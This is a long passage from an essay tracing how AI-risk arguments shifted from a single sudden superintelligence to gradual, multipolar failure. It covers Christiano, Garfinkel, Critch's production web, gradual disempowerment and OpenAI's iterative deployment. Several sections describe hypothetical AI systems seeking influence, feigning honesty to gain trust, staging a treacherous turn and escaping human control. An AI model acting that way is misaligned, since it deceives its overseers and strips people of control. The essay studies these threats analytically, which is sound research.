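Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still saw misalignment as the danger. They argued that if people used misaligned AI throughout the economy, human values could slowly lose their influence over the future. This argument depends on the gap in capability between AI and people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best. Other researchers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people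 value, none of which requires a sudden jump or even a failure of alignment.

Adamczewski thought people had worked out the newer arguments in much less detail than the old one, and that the risks unrelated to alignment would rarely be existential. He also found it unclear which arguments motivated which people. This matters because someone who fears a war over AI should do different work from someone who fears a treacherous turn.

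The newer argument about alignment also needs a reason why people wouldn't fix the problem while AI was still weak. One possibility is that a fault can be obvious but hard to repair, and a slightly misaligned system may be useful enough that its owners keep running it. If so, the danger depends largely on how developers respond to the faults they find.

### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had already questioned the older case at an effective altruism conference. He described a standard story in which a single AI makes a massive jump in ability, researchers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended and cannot stop. He thought each part was hard to connect with the way people were building AI.

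He referred his audience to Grace and Christiano for reasons to doubt the jump. He also said that the story reverses the usual order of machine learning, in which developers begin with a goal or feedback and the system becomes more capable as it trains. The story relies on human preferences being too subtle to write down, but developers had trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody could specify precisely either.

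The point about subtlety has held up well, since language models now cope with vague requests. It is less reassuring about treachery, because an AI could understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else. The point about training is also only partly reassuring, because developers who watch a system's behaviour develop may still be rewarding the wrong thing.

Garfinkel said he was not a technical researcher and that none of his doubts was decisive. He still thought AI safety and governance were more promising than most other causes, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in mind. He mainly objected that the published case rested on one book, Yudkowsky's essays and a few shorter pieces, most written before the rise of deep learning.

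He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in a cause while its reasons keep changing. This can be a sign that people are looking for reasons to support a conclusion they have already reached. An audience member asked whether he had seen this happen, and he said it had happened to him. He had first worried about catastrophic accidents, and now gave more weight to the risk that AI would cause wars or other instability. He had also spoken to some technical researchers who used to worry about a single massive jump. They still worried about accidents, but their reasons no longer depended on such a jump.

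This is some of the most direct evidence that people changed their minds, though Garfinkel gave no numbers. It also suggests that the change had begun by 2018, when Christiano's essay was still new and AI Impacts had not yet published its main results.

In 2020, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released an interview in which Garfinkel questioned three of the classic arguments, including the one that assumed a jump. He explained in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded it about a year earlier, so it reflects his views in 2019. He concluded that if people had taken this long to notice problems with the old arguments, they should be less sure of their ability to judge the new ones.

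### Interviews with optimists

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. Asya Bergal (2020) lists five in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*: Christiano, Hanson, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. All five seemed to expect AI to progress without a discontinuity.

Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, relied on this the most. He expected an AI twice as capable as a human to lead to one three times as capable, then four. He would have been much more worried if people had used the first for a few months and somebody had then suddenly released one 10,000 times as capable. He thought that with gradual progress, AI would fail in ways people could survive before it failed in ways they couldn't, and developers would learn from the earlier failures.

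Shah put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at about 10 per cent if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. He raised this to 70 per cent if takeoff was discontinuous, though he was far less sure of that figure. Taken literally, the two numbers imply that he gave a discontinuous takeoff at most a one-in-seven chance, since a higher chance would push the total risk above 10 per cent.

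Shah advised people not to take his 90 per cent estimate too literally. In the comments on Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he wrote that on another day he might have said 80 or 95. An estimate of 80 per cent would have limited the probability he could give a discontinuous takeoff to at most 29 per cent, and an estimate of 95 to at most 7. He had also been thinking only of AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, which leaves out many newer concerns.

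Shah argued in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* that a developer who goes slightly faster gains slightly more control over the future but makes extinction slightly more likely. He thought this was a bad trade for everyone, so developers who understood the risk should all choose to be careful. He would have worried more if a little extra speed made a decisive strategic advantage much more likely, or if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real. Gradual progress thus reduces both the expected gain from racing and the motive to race, but only among people who agree about the danger.

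Christiano estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10 per cent, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. He thought the argument for doom could fail in many ways. Alignment might be easy, a moderate effort might be enough, or people might agree not to build the most dangerous systems. He said he would change his mind mainly in response to evidence from more powerful AI, such as a treacherous turn that stopped short of catastrophe.

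Gleave thought AI was advancing through greater computing power rather than fundamental insights, and saw little reason to expect a jump. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that alignment was as hard as in a caricature of MIRI's position, where any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe. He expected companies to work on some alignment problems because they could not build valuable products without solving them. But he thought the field focused too much on impressive results and too little on reliability. Engineers in fields such as aeronautics had much higher standards and still had accidents with new designs.

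Hanson was the most sceptical. He thought AGI was probably centuries away and that about a hundred people working on its risks would be enough for now. He had noticed researchers distancing themselves from the idea of a sudden takeoff, which he had debated with Yudkowsky, but said he had not "heard as many substitute rationales" for starting work early. Some now argued that people would struggle to control an agent much smarter than they were. Hanson replied that economists had studied such problems between employers and employees, and that the losses tended to be limited. Shah disagreed, saying that he and others had looked for research supporting this claim and found little.

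Bergal noticed that much of the optimism depended on whether AI researchers would stop and repair a faulty system, or patch it and release it again, rather than on technical knowledge. An economist or a sociologist might be better placed to answer that question than a specialist in alignment. Shah and Christiano both said they could change their minds after learning how the relevant institutions handled similar problems.

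The interviews are poor evidence of how far opinion had moved, though they do give good evidence of why the optimists were optimistic. AI Impacts chose these people for their optimism, and Hanson and Christiano had been arguing against a sudden takeoff for years. Even Bergal's remark that Shah's 90 per cent was unusually high was based on conversations in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Bergal explained when a reader asked for evidence.

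### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to a larger group of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations including MIRI, AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five (56 per cent) replied. A shortened version of the results was published in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among six explanations. In one, labelled "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI had quickly become capable of complete world domination. Two others also involved misaligned AI. In the first of these, many systems sought influence, and in the second, systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about. The remaining three were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse,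 and "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Researchers therefore rated the scenario at the centre of the older literature about as likely as the other four. But they still worried about alignment. When Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each person's answers for the three scenarios with misaligned AI, the median total was 50 per cent.

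Researchers disagreed more than the medians show. The middle half of the answers for a single superintelligence ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, and for each scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Researchers were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds for a fair die).

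The survey also asked respondents directly whether their views had changed. Sixty-nine per cent said they had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This is the best available measure of the shift, but respondents were relying on memory and had entered the field in different years, so nobody can tell how much of the change came after Christiano's essay.

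Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also warned that people might have lowered the estimate only because other catastrophes now seemed likely to happen first. A similar problem affects the division into six scenarios. Suppose a researcher once put the risk from a single superintelligence at 5 per cent and the risk from everything else at 1 per cent. The superintelligence would account for 83 per cent of the total. If the researcher then learned of other dangers and raised the risk from everything else to 15 per cent, the superintelligence's share would fall to 25 per cent, even though the researcher still put its risk at 5 per cent.

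Earlier surveys don't provide a starting point for measuring this shift. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes two, one of 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI and another of 1,634 experts, but the figures it gives from them are about how likely a catastrophe was, not how it would come about.

### A smaller change than it looked

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance after his debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021. The essay explains that in a fast takeoff, a single developer might control the whole process and would need a solution to alignment before it began. In a slow one, many companies and governments would shape the outcome, so it would be more useful to improve people's ability to steer them. Someone with Christiano's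 odds would have to prepare for both.

Researchers also kept much of the old theory. Christiano still expected an intelligence explosion, and said people working on alignment roughly agreed about what would happen after human-level AI arrived. If a superhuman AI somehow appeared in a world with no other advanced AI, both sides would expect it to pull far ahead.

On this reading, researchers had lost confidence in a discontinuity without adopting new assumptions about intelligence. That describes the theory fairly but understates the effect on strategy. The advice to get one careful project into the lead depended on the leader having no close rivals, which people had come to doubt.

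### Those who kept the pivotal act

MIRI's researchers were the clearest exception. They still thought somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act. As Bergal understood their position, they expected human-level AI to develop quickly, perhaps discontinuously, and thought developers who found a fault would work around it and carry on.

MIRI also distrusted trial and error. Most machine-learning researchers expected to try many things and find one that worked. According to Shah, MIRI thought alignment was so hard that this approach would produce only solutions that appeared to work. On that view, a slower takeoff would allow more attempts without making any of them safe.

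MIRI was also pessimistic about persuading other developers. Christiano thought the case for AI risk was not yet very compelling, so better arguments or evidence might still persuade people. MIRI thought it was already compelling, and if developers had heard a strong argument and ignored it, there was less reason to hope they would agree to stop later.

These beliefs make a pivotal act seem necessary, but the careful project can carry one out only if it is far enough ahead to stop its rivals, and the arguments for gradual progress suggest that it won't be. Someone could accept everything MIRI believed about alignment and still conclude that no project could carry out the plan.

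Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to the plan for a different reason. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he described people who thought the only or best way to reduce the risk was for a team with safe AGI to "forcibly (even if nonviolently) shut down all other AGI projects". He considered their arguments flawed and thought that even intending such an act was harmful, because it leads to distrust and racing. A company that expects a rival to shut it down has good reason to hurry, keep its safety research to itself and ask its government for protection. He added that the most successful AI labs did not seem to hold this philosophy.

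His objection is stronger if takeoff is gradual. If takeoff lasts days, rivals might not learn of the plan until it is over. If it lasts years, they have time to find out and respond, and the careful project could lose its lead and the goodwill it needs just by announcing the plan. A project could try to keep its intention secret, but then nobody outside could judge whether it deserved to be trusted with so much power.

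In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. He accepted that this would take more coordination, but thought it might be more practical and carry less extreme risks. Some defenders of pivotal acts welcomed the suggestion and objected only to treating pivotal acts as something respectable people shouldn't discuss. The harder problem is that Critch's alternative needs broad agreement about the danger, which MIRI had largely given up on getting.

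## From one AI taking over to failure among many AI systems

Critch and Christiano both thought that people could lose control of the future even if no AI project ever gained a decisive lead. In March 2019, a year after his essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano described how this might happen in *What failure looks like*. He expected companies and governments to be using AI widely before anything went badly wrong, and he rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He described a slow failure and a sudden one that could follow this widespread use if developers had not solved alignment.

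As Adamczewski pointed out, accounts like Christiano's depend on AI's lead over people, not the best AI's lead over its nearest rival. Gradual progress may keep rival AI systems close to one another without limiting how far they all get ahead of people. Suppose ten companies have equally good AI, all of it far better than people at running businesses, drafting laws and commanding armies. None of the ten can dominate the others, but people may be unable to compete with any of these systems or check what they are doing.

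### Getting what people can measure

Machine learning works best when somebody can score the results quickly. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, it can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly score his decision. Christiano saw a similar difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between making investors richer on paper and giving them more control over real resources.

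Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expected AI to make this worse by searching through far more strategies than people could. Suppose a city rewards an AI policing system for reducing complaints and making residents feel safe. At first, the easiest way to do both may be to prevent crime. Later, it may be easier to discourage complaints and hide the police's failures. Christiano thought officials could correct this for a while by choosing better measures. But as the strategies became more complicated, people would need AI to design the measures too, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable.

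People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a time, and the growing influence of AI would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Reasonable people could argue about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In the end, human values would be one of many influences on the future, and a fairly weak one.

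Christiano's argument is more convincing for some institutions than for others. A company that builds bad bridges will find out when they fall, even if its reports look good, but voters who rely on AI for their whole picture of politics have no similar test. He also assumed that AI would do more to help people exploit a measure than to help others improve it. He argued for this assumption in general terms and offered no data.

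### Systems that seek influence

The sudden failure comes from training, which tries many slightly different ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well, because doing its job would be a good way to get more influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. Developers could give more power to systems that seemed honest, but that would give a system that wanted influence a reason to seem honest. Once AI could fool people about its honesty, only other AI could catch it, and that AI might also want influence for its own sake.

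These systems wouldn't need a leader or a shared plan. As long as institutions could shut down a misbehaving system, each would gain most by being useful. There might be occasional disasters, such as an automated company that steals money. But once people depended on AI too heavily to recover if much of it failed together, many systems would have a reason to stop cooperating at about the same time. Christiano thought this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, making conditions more unfamiliar for the rest and causing more to fail.

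People could learn little from a record of small failures. Suppose, for example, that a country relies on 1,000 automated systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, about ten fail each month and engineers get used to repairing them. If they all share one flaw that has a 1 per cent chance each month of making them all fail, the average is still ten failures a month, but typically nothing fails for years and then all 1,000 fail at once. A country that ran everything on copies of one model would be closer to the second case.

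One reader of the essay called this a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal across society instead of in a single superintelligence. The description is fair and shows how much of the older theory Christiano kept. He also thought faster progress would make both failures worse. If takeoff were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one AI lab before the rest of the world had adopted the technology.

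### Harm without a culprit

Christiano worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. A month earlier, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had described dangers that could arise even if every system worked as its developers intended. Analysts usually divided the risks from AI into accidents and misuse, which directs attention to the last person or machine to act before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding *structural risk*, in which a technology changes the situation so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

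Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War. Because of interlocking timetables, a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect by making it easier to find hidden submarines and missiles. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might use them first, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

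Competition can also contribute to what looks like a technical accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

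Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared structural risks to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope matters more than what triggers the slide. Often the risk would be about the same even if any one person or company had behaved differently. A careful AI project may therefore achieve little by its own restraint if everyone else is under the same pressure.

In 2020, Dafoe contrasted three ways of picturing advanced AI:

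- **One or a few superintelligent agents.** The main danger is that people lose control of an agent far more capable than they are, so it makes sense to concentrate on the groups most likely to build one.
- **An ecology of many systems.** Some are agents, while others are more like services or companies, and together they outperform people. Hanson and Drexler had each described a world of this kind.
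- **A general-purpose technology.** AI resembles electricity or the steam engine, and the danger comes from its effects on wages, surveillance, market power and the military balance.

Dafoe thought all three were useful and wanted people to prepare for each. If either of the last two is right, the danger is spread over many places, and so are the opportunities to reduce it. Some effects might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could leave governments less able to deal with something that did. For example, democracies would be worse at managing a crisis over advanced AI if social media and AI made it harder for them to agree on basic facts.

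In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked what technical researchers could do about such dangers. They introduced the word *prepotence* for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop even by acting together. A collection of systems could be prepotent without any one of them being superintelligent. Critch and Krueger examined how 29 areas of AI research might help humanity survive, and warned that advances in these areas might not help if people deployed them carelessly.

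### The production web

Critch gave a detailed example of failure among many systems in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions and is good enough that they can let it direct employees and even settle disputes among them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at all levels, including some chief executives.

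Highly automated companies can negotiate faster than companies run by people, so they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, buildings and electricity; others use robots to make almost anything; and one develops software that can improve the management programs. Together they form what Critch called a *production web*, which no longer needs anything from companies outside it. Within a few years, machines have replaced almost all of its human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

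Each company in the web roughly tries to produce as much as it can in its own industry. People benefit at first, because goods become very cheap. Regulators can't keep up with the transactions, and courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find few grounds to object. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

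Critch retold the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because competition to produce more pushes events in the same direction, whoever takes each step. Critch called this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.

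His example of a much faster process is a war between two countries that build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons. Each country threatens to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system misinforms them. Better detectors would make such a war less likely, as would ending the threats.

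A reader who admired the essay thought Critch had assumed too much efficiency. Big companies can survive for years without adopting the best methods, and customers may object to automation. These obstacles affect the speed of the process Critch describes more than its direction, but a slower process would give people more chances to interrupt it.

### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments under Critch's essay. He asked why a company would try to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned AI, he argued, could automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any rival, then spend the proceeds as its owners wished. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity for their factories. It would also warn the board about where events were heading. Christiano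 suspected that the AI systems in the story were misaligned in the usual way.

Critch answered that boards would give up supervision to stay competitive. At first, the AI that runs a company meets regularly with the board, which can correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act alone more often, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The AI does exactly what the board asks. Every board would like all the companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind, and antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to do it together.

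Both men thought that keeping people alive would cost very little in the long run. Supervision could cost much more. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One grows by 20 per cent a year, while its rival spends 1 per cent of its income on people and so grows by 19.8 per cent. After ten years, the first company is less than 2 per cent ahead. But if waiting for human decisions cuts the rival's growth to 10 per cent, the first company ends up 2.4 times as large. Christiano's optimism is therefore easier to accept if people can tell their AI what they want without approving each decision.

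Critch also thought of alignment as a matter of degree and warned that small faults could compound. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of the owners' intentions and the losses compounded, about 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. The losses would not compound if a nearly aligned system tended to correct its own mistakes, but Critch doubted that anyone could rely on this.

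Critch explained well how companies could drift away from their owners' wishes and people could lose control, but it is less clear why the companies would all carry on when the result was about to kill their owners. At that point, every company with reasonably aligned AI would have an overwhelming reason to bargain, and capable AI ought to make bargaining easier.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) made the fullest case that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. It began by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but institutions also need them. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour, and workers have spent much of that money on things they want. Even dictators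 need officials and soldiers who will follow orders. Cultures have depended on people to spread their ideas, so those that badly harmed their members tended to disappear.

If AI can do the work institutions now need people for, and do it more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and equipped with an AI police force would need its citizens even less. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

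For much of this time, people could live comfortably on investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions fell towards zero. In a worse outcome, AI companies would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they could not afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would be enough protection, and cite an argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting in a strong position. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually hand over control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

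One remedy is for the state to share out the wealth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly recommends responding to gradual loss of control by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Redistribution would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, and because the government would no longer depend on their taxes, they might have no way to insist that the payments continue.

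Christiano's questions to Critch also apply here. If everyone had an AI that reliably acted in their interests, it could invest, bargain and follow politics for them, and they might keep their influence without working. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals. But a person with no job, property or effective vote might give a delegate little to bargain with.

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with very little opposition, as each change reinforces the next. Jedlička points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who won limits on AI after their strike in 2023. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often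 skilled professionals, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

This is a strong objection to any forecast of smooth change, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Luddites' employers also still needed workers, and the government still needed human soldiers to put down the revolt. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could remove this dependence, resistance has to succeed while employers and governments still need people. Differences between countries also help only if the cautious ones can keep up with the rest.

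### Why people might not correct the problem early

Gradual progress ought to give people time to notice and fix these problems. Christiano expected them to fix many, but thought this could make them complacent. If they dealt with every small failure well, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take expensive precautions before a failure they couldn't survive. Governments that slowed down on their own could also fall behind economically and militarily, which would discourage others from following them.

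People may also become unable to undo earlier decisions. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have nobody else to do the work, and the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop anyone from taking the work back. But people would not hire all 100 billion at once, so they could set limits while the number was still small if they already understood the danger.

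They might not agree that there was one. A commenter on a summary of Adamczewski's essay imagined years or even decades of worsening accidents, each followed by bitter political arguments. Some countries would ban the research, while others would speed it up in the hope that smarter AI would help with alignment. Another commenter expected people to handle the problem, but admitted that this was mostly general faith in humanity and that nobody had a good account of how they would do it.

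The early-correction objection applies to some of these failures better than others. People have something definite to investigate when an automated company steals its customers' money, but not when they slowly lose influence during a boom, because the usual signs of success are all improving. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track how much of the economy AI accounts for and how many major corporate decisions it makes. Developers' experience of correcting real systems is better evidence of whether people will act on such warnings than scenarios are.

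### Whether competition calls for a singleton

If competition causes the harm, a single actor with no competitors could end it. Bostrom argued in 2004 that unrestrained competition might gradually eliminate everything people value, and that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent this. Critch thought that factories spreading across the Earth might be more likely among rivals than under one dominant power, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. Accounts of failure among many systems therefore provide a new reason to want a singleton, even though they do not rest on the earlier assumption that one project would win.

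Slow takeoff adds to this case, since aligned AI may have to compete with unaligned AI that companies and armies already use. If safety makes AI slower or more expensive, careless developers will win customers and grow. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suspected that aligned AI could not fully match unaligned AI and would therefore need a significant head start. If she is right, part of the argument for putting a careful project in the lead still holds, although several careful developers could share that head start.

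The main practical difficulty is that a project with close rivals cannot easily become a singleton. Trying may intensify the competition it was meant to end, as Critch argued about pivotal acts. A government might have a better chance than a company, but its rivals would also have stronger reasons and more means to stop it.

A singleton could also disempower people by itself. Kulveit and colleagues note that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers to compete with other states. A world government with AI workers and soldiers would have no such need. It could treat people well without falling behind a rival, but nothing outside it would force it to. People would have to rely on the goals of the humans or AI in charge.

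Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a common ruler. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A similar agreement on AI would require countries to define the problem, decide what to prohibit, detect violations and punish them. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty after 30 years, so even a successful agreement may not be permanent. Cheating on an AI agreement would also probably bring much larger rewards than cheating on the Montreal Protocol did.

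Critch wanted more researchers to work on how AI-run companies and countries could bargain with each other. He thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to make their AI do what they wanted, but much less reason to solve this shared problem. Kosoy replied that people with aligned AI could ask it to design the cooperation they needed, so solving alignment might be enough. That would work if the AI could find a deal and get rivals to accept it before competition took control away from the people the AI served.

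An agreement strong enough to inspect every data centre and punish every violator would have some of the powers of a singleton. But countries could create it together and limit it to AI, without one country first defeating the rest. They would also need people or machines they could trust to enforce it. If AI systems already ran their inspections and armed forces, the treaty would be only as reliable as those systems.

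## Learning from each AI system in turn, with many developers

Under the old case for a decisive project, alignment had to work on the first serious attempt, because a takeoff lasting days would leave no time to correct mistakes. If AI improves gradually, developers can release weaker systems first, watch how each one fails, and use what they learn to make the next one safer. OpenAI calls this *iterative deployment*.

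### Small failures before large ones

Drexler gave the general argument in 2019. He thought he could predict what kinds of things the developers of advanced AI would know about their systems, though not the specifics. The developers would have worked with several generations of similar, simpler systems and seen how those succeeded and failed. Physicists ran low-power nuclear chain reactions before anyone set off a nuclear explosion, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Image-recognition programs misread handwritten digits, and later mislabelled photographs, before anyone used them in self-driving cars.

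These examples show that small failures usually come first, but not that people always learn enough from them, since large aircraft crashed too. In the nuclear example, physicists also relied on theory, which they used to deliberately keep the first reactions small. Yudkowsky had used the same history to argue that people need to understand a process before they can approach a dangerous threshold safely.

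Drexler also expected developers to get used to surprises, because a type of AI that could one day produce an enormously surprising ability would probably have produced some impressive surprises already. He thought developers would study, avoid or tolerate unexpected failures, but wouldn't ignore them. Tolerating a failure may still cause trouble, because a company can know about a fault and keep selling the product.

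He cautioned that if existing computers were already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI, and only the software was missing, change could be faster than with any earlier technology. He thought developers could still avoid disaster if they had "informed caution and a security mindset". He also expected safety researchers to advise AI developers, or at least the responsible ones.

For the strategy to work, several things have to be true:

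- Dangerous faults appear in some form while AI is still too weak to do irreparable harm.
- People notice them. A treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, would prevent this.
- A fix that works on one system also works on stronger ones.
- Developers have time to find the fix and apply it before they build the next system.
- Rivals take the same care, or at least don't overtake the developers who do.

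Smooth progress doesn't guarantee enough time to fix one system's faults before the next system arrives. Suppose a serious fault takes two months to find and fix. If the next generation of AI arrives after a year, developers have ten months to spare. If the following intervals are six months, three months and six weeks, the last fix comes two weeks too late. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, an online summary of Google DeepMind's safety plan, proposes using AI to speed up the safety work as well. This should help with tasks such as writing tests, but less with faults that appear only after people have used a system for a long time.

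### OpenAI's change of view

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI worried that people would use the model maliciously, so it released only a small version at first, then larger versions in stages, and the full model in November.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the company's wider strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). OpenAI would deploy successively stronger systems and gain experience with each, because it believed a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one. People would have time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulations. OpenAI also expected wide access to its models to decentralise power and bring in more people's ideas. But it said it would change its plans significantly if the risks of deployment, such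 as "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI arriving in "a discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI drew opposite advice from the discontinuous and continuous views of AI progress. If AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers can only practise for that moment, so they learn about safety by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its initial decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. This explains why people in the field disagreed so sharply about the release of ChatGPT.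 Those who expected a jump thought the release made AGI more dangerous, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

In the statement's original wording, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the discontinuous view led to caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". "Disproportionate" makes the treatment of GPT-2 sound like a mistake, while the later wording makes it sound like a reasonable way to learn under a different theory.

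Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and thought its caution was justified. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its history. He considered the GPT-2 release fully consistent with iterative deployment, and the dates support this view, since OpenAI released the model in stages. A developer that expects continuous progress can still begin with a small release.

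Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That rule would be risky for a new type of system because most of the evidence about its dangers comes from using it, so developers who must have proof before they hold back will usually get it too late.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, another criticism published on MIRI's website, asked what OpenAI meant by "continuous". It also argued that the company's plan for preventing superintelligence from killing everyone relied on unproven assumptions that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving. The question is fair because continuous progress could take weeks or decades, and developers can learn much more over decades.

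OpenAI acknowledged some limits, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said a future model might be too risky to release in the usual way. In that case, OpenAI might give access only to trusted users, confine the model to a restricted environment, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. Each option would reduce the danger, but the first two would also reduce what OpenAI could learn from ordinary use.

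### Whether more developers make AI safer

OpenAI also wrote that no single organisation could ensure that AGI was safe. If several developers work on the problem, they can check one another's claims and try different methods, and one company's mistake is less likely to be catastrophic. If there were only one project, there might be nobody outside it who understood the technology well enough to object. Drexler had similarly argued that developers could have AI systems look for faults in each other's work.

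The main argument against having many developers is that competition pressures them to release their models quickly. If a careful company spends two months fixing each model and its rival spends none, the rival can win customers in that time. The careful company may then shorten its tests, so that the least careful developer determines how quickly everyone releases models.

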